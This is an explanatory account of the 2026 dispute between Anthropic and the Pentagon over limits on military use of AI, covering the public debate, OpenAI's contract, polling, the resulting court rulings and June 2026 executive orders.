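Hegseth and Trump had made the legitimacy claim in social media posts. Over the next few weeks, executives, bloggers and policy analysts debated it at length. Hardly any of them thought a contractor should run the armed forces, but they disagreed about whether Anthropic had tried to and about what a government may do to a company that turns it down.

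### Elected leaders or corporate executives

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, put the claim as a question on X: "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* quotes much of his post. Luckey argued that even a reasonable-sounding restriction contains policy decisions. If a contract allows autonomous systems only for defense, someone must decide whether it is defensive to protect a ship during an attack, or to station a carrier group off a country that considers the Americans the aggressors. If the contract binds the military, the supplier gets some say in that decision.

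Luckey also raised a practical objection, telling Axios that if every supplier had its own rules, planners would have to check each operation against "five different companies' versions" of them. That is a real problem, but it has nothing to do with elections, since it would also arise if the public elected the boards of all five suppliers.

Luckey applied the principle to customers as well as uses. According to *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026), he said the government should decide whom he may sell to, and that anything else moves toward a "corporatocracy". His example was Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018, which he thought would have given executives more power over foreign policy than the president. But although the Pentagon lost a supplier, it continued Maven with other contractors and did not change its policy.

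One reply to Luckey is that a defense secretary is not the electorate. Birchtree's *What are you going to do, stop me?* points out that the Pentagon was relying on executive power alone, without a law passed by Congress. "Elected leaders", in Luckey's question, therefore meant appointees making choices that Congress had not made. This doesn't mean the Pentagon lacked the authority to insist on its own contract terms, because an elected president had appointed Hegseth and a department does not need a new law for every purchase.

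The other main reply was that declining to sell something is not governing. Scott Alexander had made it before the deadline, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*. He thought that citizens owe the state what the law requires, and that the law includes freedom of contract and freedom of conscience. If officials found a statute that compelled Anthropic to help, he thought the company should obey it or accept the punishment for civil disobedience.

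For that reason he considered the Defense Production Act less bad than a supply-chain designation. Officials who used the act would have to publicly force unwilling scientists to work on surveillance, and he thought the bad publicity was a proper restraint on them.

Rob Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, thinks Luckey's appeal to democracy confuses the public's control over what the government does with the government's control over what each citizen will do for it. He argues that democracy involves the first but doesn't imply the second, which he associates with China and North Korea.

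This reply works better for a flat refusal than for a sale with conditions. If a printer refuses to make recruitment posters, the Army finds another printer, and nobody thinks the first one has set recruitment policy. But if the printer makes the posters and forbids the Army to hang them near schools, someone has to decide what "near" means, and Luckey's objection applies. Anthropic was selling with conditions, though the government's remedy is still to use another supplier.

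Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who worked on Trump's AI Action Plan, reached a similar view. In passages quoted in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, he granted that Anthropic's terms felt more like policy than technical limits, and that the military probably shouldn't accept such terms. He wrote that the rational response was to cancel the contract and say publicly why. By threatening the company's whole business instead, he argued, the government showed every investor that property stays private only until the government wants it for national security.

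Luckey's argument therefore supports ending the contract, but it doesn't justify the designation by itself. He backed the designation anyway, and in Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* he said he would have gone further. In the same interview he said that somebody could probably have gotten "something equivalent to those policies" with more tact, which would mean the trouble was partly Anthropic's manners. That is hard to reconcile with his post on X, where he called such limits a position that the country could not possibly accept.

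The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused Anthropic's defenders of hypocrisy, saying that people who had wanted government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin, who has called for more oversight for years, answered that someone can support a fire chief's power to close streets and still object when the chief closes them at random and charges people to pass. He is right that someone can support a power and object to how it is used. But he is also judging the state partly by what it decides, and anyone who holds the legitimacy claim strictly would say that the state's right to decide can't depend on what it decides.

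### Ben Thompson's argument from power

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, published "Anthropic and Alignment" just after the United States had begun bombing Iran. He uses the war as his starting point. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Law has force only where someone can enforce it. Nobody can enforce international law on powerful states, so strength settles their disputes.
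2. A few capabilities are strong enough to limit what the United States can do. It can bomb Iran, but it can't bomb North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.
3. Amodei himself puts AI in this class. In January he said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".
4. If AI is that powerful, a company that builds it and keeps the final say over its use is building a power base that could rival the US military.
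5. If a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have had every incentive to destroy it.
6. Anthropic must therefore accept a subordinate position and leave decisions about use to Congress and the president. Otherwise the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

The third step relies heavily on one remark. Amodei was discussing which country should get the chips in the AI race, but Thompson applies the remark to who holds power inside the United States. This is partly fair, because few people have forecast more powerful AI than Amodei. But Thompson concedes that current models do not rival the military, so the fourth step is about future models, while the dispute was about a contract for current ones.

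Thompson calls Luckey's appeal to democracy a good argument and says his own is "much more basic and brutal". None of its six steps depends on elections. The economics writer Noah Smith endorses the argument in Noahpinion and writes that no state, "a republic, a democracy, or otherwise", could be expected to let such a company exist. His reason is the state's monopoly on force, which Barnett and Scher had raised in 2025. He notes that Americans may own guns but not tanks with working cannons or nuclear bombs.

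Thompson does make the legitimacy claim elsewhere in the essay. He asks what standard should decide permitted uses if not laws passed by an elected Congress, and objects that Amodei is "not elected and not accountable to the public". The essay therefore contains two arguments, and readers reacted to different ones. The journalist Nilay Patel called a passage with the last three steps "a full-throated case for fascism". John Gruber (2026), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, read the same passage as a case against corporatocracy and asked whether elected leaders or contractors' chief executives set defense policy.

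Gruber's defense suits the parts of the essay about accountability. It doesn't justify the passage he quoted, because the reasoning there would support any government strong enough to act on it. Gruber also observed that Congress was absent from the affair, even from the renaming of the Defense Department, which legally requires an act of Congress.

Wiblin's main objection is that Thompson moves from predicting coercion to accepting it. TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), a summary of an interview, reports that Thompson meant the argument as a description and did not endorse the Pentagon's conduct. A prediction of coercion can be useful without endorsing the coercion or showing that it is justified, as when someone warns a shopkeeper that the local gang burns down shops that don't pay. But Thompson's essay goes further than a warning when he writes that an independent power structure "simply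 isn't tolerable" for the United States.

Wiblin also doubts that Thompson's reasoning explains what the government did. He argues that officials who believed companies were building something like private nuclear weapons would worry about every such company. They would try to stop the designs from leaking to China, send Congress legislation, and avoid alienating the researchers. Instead, they punished one lab over contract terms and signed up its competitors.

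The remedy in Thompson's sixth step is also too weak for the danger in his fourth, because a sale without limits would leave private companies in control of the arsenal. If the comparison holds, it implies compulsory state control of every frontier lab, which is step 4 or higher on the scale of state control. Smith comes closer to accepting this, since he expects any state to try to seize control of frontier AI "in some way" once the technology is about to become a weapon of mass destruction.

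### What "any lawful use" leaves to the law

Thompson shared some of Anthropic's worry about surveillance. He wrote that many protections people attribute to the law actually came from the effort surveillance used to take, and that AI removes that effort.

Suppose an agency buys location and browsing records for a million Americans, which it may do without a warrant. An analyst needs a day to turn one person's records into a profile of where they sleep, worship and see a doctor. With 200 analysts working 250 days a year, the agency would need 20 years to profile all million people. If a model could do the same work in a minute, a hundred copies running at once would finish in about a week. Both programs might be equally lawful, because the law was written when only the first was possible. A contract for "any lawful use" would allow the second as well.

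Alexander was more worried about officials who break the law. Most of the work would be classified, so a lab that suspected an illegal program might be unable to mention it in public, let alone challenge it in court. He admitted that this secrecy also weakens a contractual promise, since it is hard to sue over secret conduct. Anthropic's two exceptions had the same problem.

Thompson called for new laws and stronger oversight, as did Daniel Castro (2026) in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*. Castro is a vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose funders include corporations. He wanted Congress to define the boundaries of military AI in statute and investigate whether existing oversight was adequate. He also wanted the Pentagon to publish detailed rules on human control, auditing and accountability. He argued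 that a limit is not real if one side can bargain it away, and that if a cabinet secretary and a chief executive settle the matter privately, either one's successor can reopen it.

Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) also found that the most consequential questions about AI were being settled in contract negotiations rather than in legislatures. It contrasted this with nuclear technology and aviation, which have binding treaties.

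Castro thought the Pentagon should keep ultimate authority over lawful use, but he saw no reason for it to reject every safeguard that a developer builds in. Suppliers in aerospace and cybersecurity routinely attach safety standards and operating limits to their products. He also warned that pressure on the labs could drive some out of the federal market and lead others to strip out safeguards to stay in it.

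His proposal fits the legitimacy claim better than any other in this debate, because legislators would vote on the disputed uses. Its weakness is that legislation takes time, and the Pentagon wanted its terms accepted before Congress had acted. OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon the same night the talks with Anthropic collapsed.

### OpenAI's agreement as a test case

OpenAI agreed on February 27 to supply models for classified work. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published the next day, includes excerpts from the contract and lists three things the company's technology would not be used for: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The first two closely resemble Anthropic's exceptions. But the contract also lets the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes",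 which Anthropic had refused to allow.

The original wording relied heavily on existing law. On surveillance, it ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", as consistent with the Fourth Amendment and several statutes and orders. It might still have allowed the million profiles, because an official could have argued that a broker's records were not private, since anyone can buy them, or that a program with some rules was not unconstrained.

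After criticism, OpenAI and the department added language on March 2 that bars the intentional use of the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, specifically including tracking or monitoring them with commercially acquired personal data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The amendment closed the most obvious gap, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still allow a search aimed at foreigners that also collects information about Americans.

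| | Anthropic's position in February | OpenAI's agreement, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Everything except two uses | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires human control |
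| Control after delivery | Could only offer replacement models | OpenAI runs the models and updates their safeguards |

The limit on weapons in OpenAI's contract is weaker as written than Anthropic's. It applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the department writes its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published clause on testing cites the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive, but the clause on human control gives no date for the laws or policies it refers to.

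OpenAI relied more on its technical arrangements. The models run only in the cloud, behind OpenAI's own safety filters, and OpenAI staff with security clearances help the government use them. OpenAI argues that cloud-only access rules out autonomous weapons because they need a model running on the weapon itself. This is persuasive for a drone that may lose its connection, but less so for the base facing a drone swarm in Michael's example, which could have a reliable link to a data center and 90 seconds to use it.

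These arrangements arguably give OpenAI more power over military use than Anthropic had. OpenAI said the contract let it make changes at its own discretion if its models were not refusing requests they should refuse. That is close to the power over Claude that Michael had cited in calling Anthropic a threat. A filter that blocked a commander's request during a battle would be at least as inconvenient as having to phone the supplier.

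Altman said OpenAI would defer to the government on policy. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic* reproduces a question-and-answer session in which he said he did not believe "unelected leaders of private companies" should have as much power as an elected government. He said OpenAI would switch the models off if the department broke the rules, but not because it disagreed with a lawful military decision. He thought Anthropic might have wanted more operational control, and that it had focused on specific prohibitions, while OpenAI was comfortable citing the law.

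This division of roles is clear as long as both sides agree on what the law says. Altman acknowledged that they might not. Asked whether he worried about being designated a supply-chain risk himself after a dispute over legality, he said yes. His deference also had limits. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that he said he was "terrified" of AI companies acting as if they had more power than the government, but also that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because it would violate the Constitution. An unelected executive would then be overruling Congress on a constitutional question, at least for his own product.

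Accounts differ on whether Anthropic could have had the same deal as OpenAI. Lewin, the State Department official, said OpenAI and xAI had accepted the compromise that Anthropic rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. Altman said some of the terms were different, and that OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every lab. Lewin spoke before the March 2 amendment, so the compromise he described cannot have included the ban on using purchased data, which was close to what Amodei had wanted. In a memo, Amodei accused OpenAI of lying to the public about its dealings with the Pentagon, according to Noahpinion.

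The amendment is awkward for the Pentagon. If surveillance with purchased data is lawful, the department agreed to let a supplier forbid a lawful use, less than a week after Hegseth had denounced Anthropic for insisting on the same thing. If it is unlawful, as OpenAI says the department regards mass domestic surveillance, then the written promise gave up no lawful use, and the department could have made the same promise to Anthropic. Either way, the department did not object to every limit set by a supplier. Tone and trust seem to have mattered a good deal, as Luckey said.

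On the scale of state control, the agreement falls between steps 1 and 2. In principle, the military can use OpenAI's technology for any lawful purpose, but the company keeps some control through its filters and the extra clause. OpenAI said the deal was worth a few million dollars, compared with annual revenue of more than $20 billion. Altman said he had rushed the deal to calm relations between the Pentagon and the industry, and later said it looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Chatham House.

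### Warnings of nationalization

At a conference held by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in early March, Palantir chief executive Alex Karp said that if Silicon Valley took away everyone's white-collar job and also "screw[ed] the military", the result would be nationalization. Karp reasoned that job losses would turn educated, mostly Democratic voters against the labs, and that refusing the military would turn the right against them (Gioino, 2026, *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*). Left and right would then agree on taking over the companies.

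This is a forecast about voters' anger, and Karp used it to urge the labs to cooperate. It could be true whether or not executives have the right to decide how AI is used. A lab could respond to it by helping the Pentagon and sparing some jobs while keeping its unelected leadership. Karp also had money at stake, because Palantir's main AI platform runs on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. If Anthropic's models were no longer used in defense work, Palantir would have to rebuild products in the middle of its contracts.

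The events of that week only partly fit Karp's forecast. The government reacted harshly to a refusal, but it excluded Anthropic and bought from other labs. A state has little need to seize a lab that refuses if it can find another that is willing. Karp's warning would be more plausible if all the labs refused together, or if only one had a model that the military could not do without.

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, replied "Good point". A reader of Noahpinion noted that the same logic would apply to Musk's Starlink satellite internet service, since he had at times decided where it would work in a war. The reader was also struck that Anthropic's critics on the right did not foresee a Democratic president designating SpaceX, Palantir or Anduril.

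Altman went further than Karp in one respect by suggesting that government development might be desirable. According to Futurism, he wrote that he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but added that he didn't know and that it did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory". Someone can prefer a public project in principle and still sell to the government while none exists, so the remark is consistent with a new supply contract, even if the combination seems odd.

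Kevin Roose, who co-hosts the technology podcast *Hard Fork*, feared that the dispute was an "early dress rehearsal" for nationalization. His co-host Casey Newton thought Altman did not want nationalization now and may have hoped to relieve the pressure for it with a deal other labs could join. Newton read OpenAI's agreement as an attempt to preserve partnership with the state by giving it most of what it might otherwise take.

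### What the public thought

In several polls on the dispute, more Americans sided with the companies' right to set limits than with the Pentagon. Wiblin cited one of these polls against Luckey, asking whether it was democratic to deny people the restrictions they wanted on their own military.

Morning Consult conducted the earliest survey on February 25, two days before the deadline. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) gives the results. After the designation, YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026) and Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reported similar results. The Economist/YouGov (2026) gives the sample for the YouGov poll.

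| Poll | Sample | Company may set limits | Military should have access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, February 25 | 1,976 adults | 53%: may restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons | 29%: must give the military full access |
| The Economist/YouGov, March 6–9 | 1,563 adult citizens | 44%: may restrict how the military uses its AI tools | 25%: military may use them any way it wants |
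| Change Research, March 8–12 | 1,541 registered voters | 42%: may decide, whatever the military wants | 17%: military may use any important US technology |

The wording probably explains some of the differences. ITIF's question named surveillance and autonomous weapons, which makes limits sound more attractive. Change Research offered a compromise between the company and the military, and 23% chose it. Demand Progress (2026) and Americans for Responsible Innovation (*Three quarters of Americans support limits on AI surveillance, autonomous weapons*, 2026) also published polls showing support for limits, but both are advocacy groups that were campaigning on the issue.

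Opinion split sharply by party. In the YouGov poll, Democrats favored the companies' right to restrict military use by 64% to 10%, while Republicans favored the military by 47% to 24%. When Change Research described the dispute and named Hegseth and Anthropic, 62% of Republicans sided with Hegseth and 78% of Democrats with Anthropic. But in a poll taken before Trump attacked the company, 43% of Republicans said companies should be allowed to set limits, according to an ITIF memo (2026). The timing is consistent with Trump having changed Republicans' minds, but the polls' questions differ too much to prove it.

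Luckey could fairly reply that voters elect a president and legislators who can weigh the details, and that a 44% plurality in a survey, on a question most people had only just heard of, gives no company a mandate. But the polls do undercut any suggestion that the Pentagon was doing what the public clearly wanted.

None of the answer choices in the table was that Congress should decide. Change Research found that respondents who chose "something else" and wrote comments frequently called for congressional oversight.

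## March–November 2026: what the courts and Congress decided about the dispute

On March 9, 2026, Anthropic sued the government in two courts, and by late September it had won in one and lost in the other. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic under a different law. Neither court decided who should set the limits on military AI.

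### Two designations under two laws

Anthropic needed two lawsuits because Hegseth had designated it a supply-chain risk twice on March 3. One designation relied on section 3252, the 2010 law about adversaries sabotaging national security systems. The other relied on section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company can challenge a section 3252 designation in an ordinary federal trial court, but Congress required challenges to section 4713 designations to go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

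| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result by November 2026 | Unlawful | Upheld, with a request for rehearing pending |

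Lin's case was also broader, covering Trump's order that every agency stop using Claude and Hegseth's announcement that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic.

### Lin's first ruling

On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that suspended both announcements and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. Chambers, a legal directory, reports that in her 43-page opinion Lin found Anthropic likely to win on all three theories she addressed: that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process, and gone beyond what the procurement law allowed.

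Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes Lin as writing that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command. She thought the much wider measures looked like punishment. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) likewise did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products and allowed it to switch to other suppliers by lawful means.

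On April 2, the government appealed Lin's order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but didn't request an emergency suspension of the order. Both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### An "unwanted vendor" in wartime

Lin's order did not affect the section 4713 designation, which Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit on March 11 to suspend. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on April 8. They wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", which they left for later, and they compared only the harm each side would suffer.

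The judges thought Anthropic's harm was mainly financial, and noted evidence that the dispute had also helped its business, including Amodei telling employees that Claude was second in the app store. But they said a suspension would make the military "prolong its dealings with an unwanted vendor" during a major conflict. They did not want a court managing how, "and through whom", the Pentagon obtained AI in wartime.

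The worry about an unwanted vendor is weaker than it seems, because Lin had just shown that a court can suspend a designation and still let the government drop the vendor. The judges made a better point about contractors. Without the designation, the Pentagon might keep receiving Claude inside other companies' products. Lin later answered that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. But the government would first have to bar Anthropic through the ordinary procedure, which gives the company a chance to respond.

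The judges' reluctance resembles the legitimacy claim, except that it was about limits on judges' power, not company executives' power. They thought the choice of a military supplier belonged mainly to the department running the war. But they based this on the usual deference to the executive branch on national security and did not mention elections.

### The government's arguments in San Francisco

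Lin made her final ruling on August 27, without a trial, because the two sides did not dispute the important facts. To win its retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

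The government first argued that the case involved no speech, only a disagreement over contract terms. Lin replied that Amodei had been publicly discussing the proper limits on the government's use of frontier AI. People can speak on a matter of public concern while negotiating a contract.

The government then said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Lin found two problems with this claim. First, Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the government praised Claude and gave the company a high security clearance. Concern about a supply-chain risk appeared in the record only after the dispute reached the press. Second, the government had told her it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. She reasoned that if this were so, accepting the contract would not have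 prevented the designation, so Anthropic's refusal alone does not explain it.

The government also argued that it has more freedom when it acts as a buyer than when it regulates the public. That is true, and the argument would have helped if the Pentagon had only canceled a contract. But Hegseth had also tried to stop private companies from dealing with each other on work unrelated to the military. His lawyers conceded that no statute allowed this and asked Lin to assume he had not meant it. She declined because he had announced that the ban took effect immediately and had never withdrawn it.

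The legitimacy claim had little success as a legal argument. Michael came closest to making it in his memo, where he wrote that Anthropic wanted limits beyond those in the law and so sought an "operational veto". He argued that this alone made the company a supply-chain risk. In a later filing, the government warned that Anthropic might change a model to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". Both passages object to a company's judgment replacing the state's, but section 3252 is about sabotage, which Lin read as meaning covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly.

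Hegseth's post about "unelected tech executives" helped Anthropic's case. Lin quoted his complaints about the company's "arrogance" and "Silicon Valley ideology" as evidence that he was retaliating for its speech. She treated his accusation that it wanted to "seize veto power" as part of an effort to make a public example of the company. He could probably have made the same argument about elected government with less legal risk in a letter ending the contract.

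### The hearing Anthropic never had

Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process. Such a claim requires both a damaged reputation and the loss of something the company had a legal right to. In a 1971 case, the Supreme Court sided with a woman whose name officials had posted in liquor stores as an excessive drinker, because the posting both shamed her and stopped shops from selling to her. The government had labeled Anthropic an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work.

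Giving Anthropic a chance to respond might have made a difference. Michael's memo relied heavily on the idea that Anthropic could disable or change Claude during combat, and on March 17 he told the court this was reasonably likely. In his next declaration, dated a week later and filed after Anthropic had explained how it delivers its models, he dropped the point and discussed only the risk from new models. Anthropic could have given him the same explanation before the designation.

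Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, although he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He said a reorganization had given his office the job, but the department had not changed the rule.

Lin found that Anthropic had not proved its claim that Trump had no legal authority to tell every agency to stop using its technology. His order was instead unlawful because it was retaliation and gave the company no hearing. The case would be different if a president stopped agencies from buying a product for a neutral reason.

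The government's later conduct made its fears harder to believe. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 to discuss Anthropic's Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, according to news reports that Lin cites. The agency is part of the Pentagon, which was removing Claude because it considered the model a danger to its systems.

Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* on August 28, the day after Lin's final ruling. He had filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another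 supplier, which Lin had left the Pentagon free to do, but it doesn't explain why a maker of military trucks should have to stop using Claude for its civilian payroll.

### The D.C. Circuit and the word "manipulate"

In May, Katsas and Rao seemed skeptical of Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that they asked whether a court could second-guess Hegseth and suggested that unpredictable AI and a lack of trust might be enough reason for him to act. On September 25 they ruled for the Pentagon, with Henderson dissenting.

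The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate", the last verb in the 2018 law. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic argued that the word implies a bad motive because it follows words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". The majority disagreed. People also use the word neutrally, as when a physiotherapist manipulates a stiff shoulder. In the majority's view, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation by training it to refuse some tasks.

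As quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the definition of a supply chain risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why". They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would train Claude to refuse work that the department considered necessary and permitted by contract.

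Henderson thought this misread the law. She wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Her reading seems closer to the law's purpose, because the majority's is hard to limit. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI's Pentagon agreement lets the company change its safety filters at its own discretion. If such restrictions count as manipulation, a defense secretary could have grounds to exclude almost any lab, though the secretary would still have to find that the exclusion was necessary and that milder measures were not reasonably available. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the trade association CCIA, makes a similar complaint about uncertainty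 for contractors, though CCIA had supported Anthropic in court.

The majority also relied on the unresolved contract dispute, so a lab on good terms with the Pentagon would have less to fear. But a lab's risk would then depend partly on how well it got along with the officials in office.

The two courts' readings of the two laws are compatible. A company can manipulate its own product without being an adversary who subverts it, and the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The courts' constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, because the majority rejected speech and due process claims much like those Lin had accepted. The courts differed partly because they reviewed different actions. The D.C. Circuit considered only an exclusion from Pentagon work, for which Hegseth had also declared an urgent national security need. Lin considered a ban covering the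 whole government and much private business, and she found no urgency.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November.

### Claude leaves the Pentagon

By April 8, while the court cases were still under way, the Pentagon had canceled its contracts with Anthropic and begun removing Claude. A March 5 instruction had given its offices 180 days, until September 1, to remove it. The department said in a statement, reported by the BBC on October 5, that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". It had also removed them from the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies.

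Lin's ruling for Anthropic limited the harm to the company but did not keep Claude in military use. Under the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld, contractors must stop using Claude for Pentagon work but may keep using it for everything else, which Hegseth's original announcement would have forbidden. Civilian agencies may also buy from Anthropic again. The company had estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

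Hegseth treated the September ruling as complete vindication. "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk," he wrote on X. He did not mention that Lin had found his other designation unlawful a month earlier.

### What the rulings leave open

| Question | Lin | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| May the government stop buying from a supplier? | Yes, unless its only purpose is to silence criticism | Yes |
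| May it punish a supplier for its public position? | No | Found that this exclusion did not violate free speech |
| May a supplier limit how its product is used? | Not decided, but openly stated limits are not sabotage | Not decided, but limits built into a product can justify excluding it |

Nobody in either case disputed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. If Hegseth had ended the contract in February and bought another model, as Dean Ball recommended, Anthropic would have had little to sue over. But Lin wrote that earlier cases had already ruled out ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when she asked whether officials could do this.

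The courts differ less than their results suggest on whether officials may punish a company for its opinions. The D.C. Circuit found enough evidence of another reason for the exclusion, and did not say that dislike of a company's opinions would have been a valid one. The two kinds of reason can be hard to separate in practice, because a supplier's opinions about its product often shape how it builds the product. A secretary who resents what a lab says about autonomous weapons may be able to point to how the lab trains its model, and a court would then have to decide whether the statements or the training motivated him.

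Neither court held that a supplier has a right to attach limits to what it sells the military, or that the government has a right to buy without them. Anthropic kept its two exceptions but lost the military as a customer. Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, so no judge had to decide whether the government can force a lab to remove its restrictions. Such a case would have tested the legitimacy claim much better than either designation did, because the government would have been trying to control the technology instead of getting rid of it.

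Katsas came closest to saying who should decide. According to the Clearinghouse's summary of his opinion, he considered balancing the risks of a new technology part of the secretary's responsibility. But he was interpreting a power over purchases that Congress had given the secretary, which is much narrower than a general right to decide how companies build AI or what it may be used for.

### Congress in the court record

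Congress was involved in these cases mainly through two procurement laws it passed in 2010 and 2018. The laws concern untrustworthy suppliers and do not address surveillance by AI or autonomous weapons, the uses that Anthropic and the Pentagon had argued about.

For each designation, the 2010 law requires the defense secretary to tell the relevant committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical notices that did not discuss any alternatives. If he had complied, he would have had to explain why the Pentagon could not simply cancel the contract.

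The government called such mistakes harmless. Lin noted that Congress had not asked for more information, but she would not guess what it might have done with a proper explanation. Michael had listed Congress first among those who should make policy on military AI, and critics of both sides wanted it to settle the dispute. The notices gave its committees a formal opportunity to question the Pentagon, but they did not use it to take up that role.

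The September ruling gives Congress a more specific reason to act, because much now depends on how judges read one verb. Legislators could limit section 4713 to adversaries, as the older law does, or exempt restrictions that a supplier openly states in its contract. Either change would protect a lab like Anthropic from exclusion under section 4713. But the Pentagon could still buy another lab's model and use it to assemble files on Americans from purchased data, wherever the law allows that. To prevent that, Congress would have to restrict what the military may do, as Castro urged in March.

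## June 2026: voluntary model review, new military AI rules and proposals for public ownership

In June 2026, while Anthropic's lawsuits were ongoing, Trump set general terms for the government's dealings with frontier labs. On June 2 he invited them to let officials examine their most capable models before release. On June 5 he told military and intelligence agencies to make sure no supplier could switch off or alter the AI they depend on. The same day he suggested that AI companies might give the public some of their shares. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wanted a law that would take half of each large AI company.

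### A review that labs can decline

The June 2 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) covers models with advanced cyber capabilities. It gave officials until August 1 to develop a classified set of tests and a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed the threshold, after consulting other officials. The order would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking, whereas Biden's testers were also meant to look for biological and chemical dangers.

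A lab can ask whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the lab can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government may help choose. This limited release may come well before the public one.

Suppose a lab plans to give a new model to a few banks and power companies on September 1, and to everyone on October 1. Officials could start testing it on August 2. If they find on August 22 that it can break into software that many hospitals use, they would have ten days to warn the lab and have the software repaired before anyone else gets the model. The order also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find such flaws and distribute repairs with the industry's voluntary help.

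But officials could not make the lab fix the model or postpone its release. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials could still press the lab in private, and a lab that ignored a warning would have to justify that decision if hospitals were later hacked. This is step 3 on the scale of state control, the same as Biden's voluntary testing.

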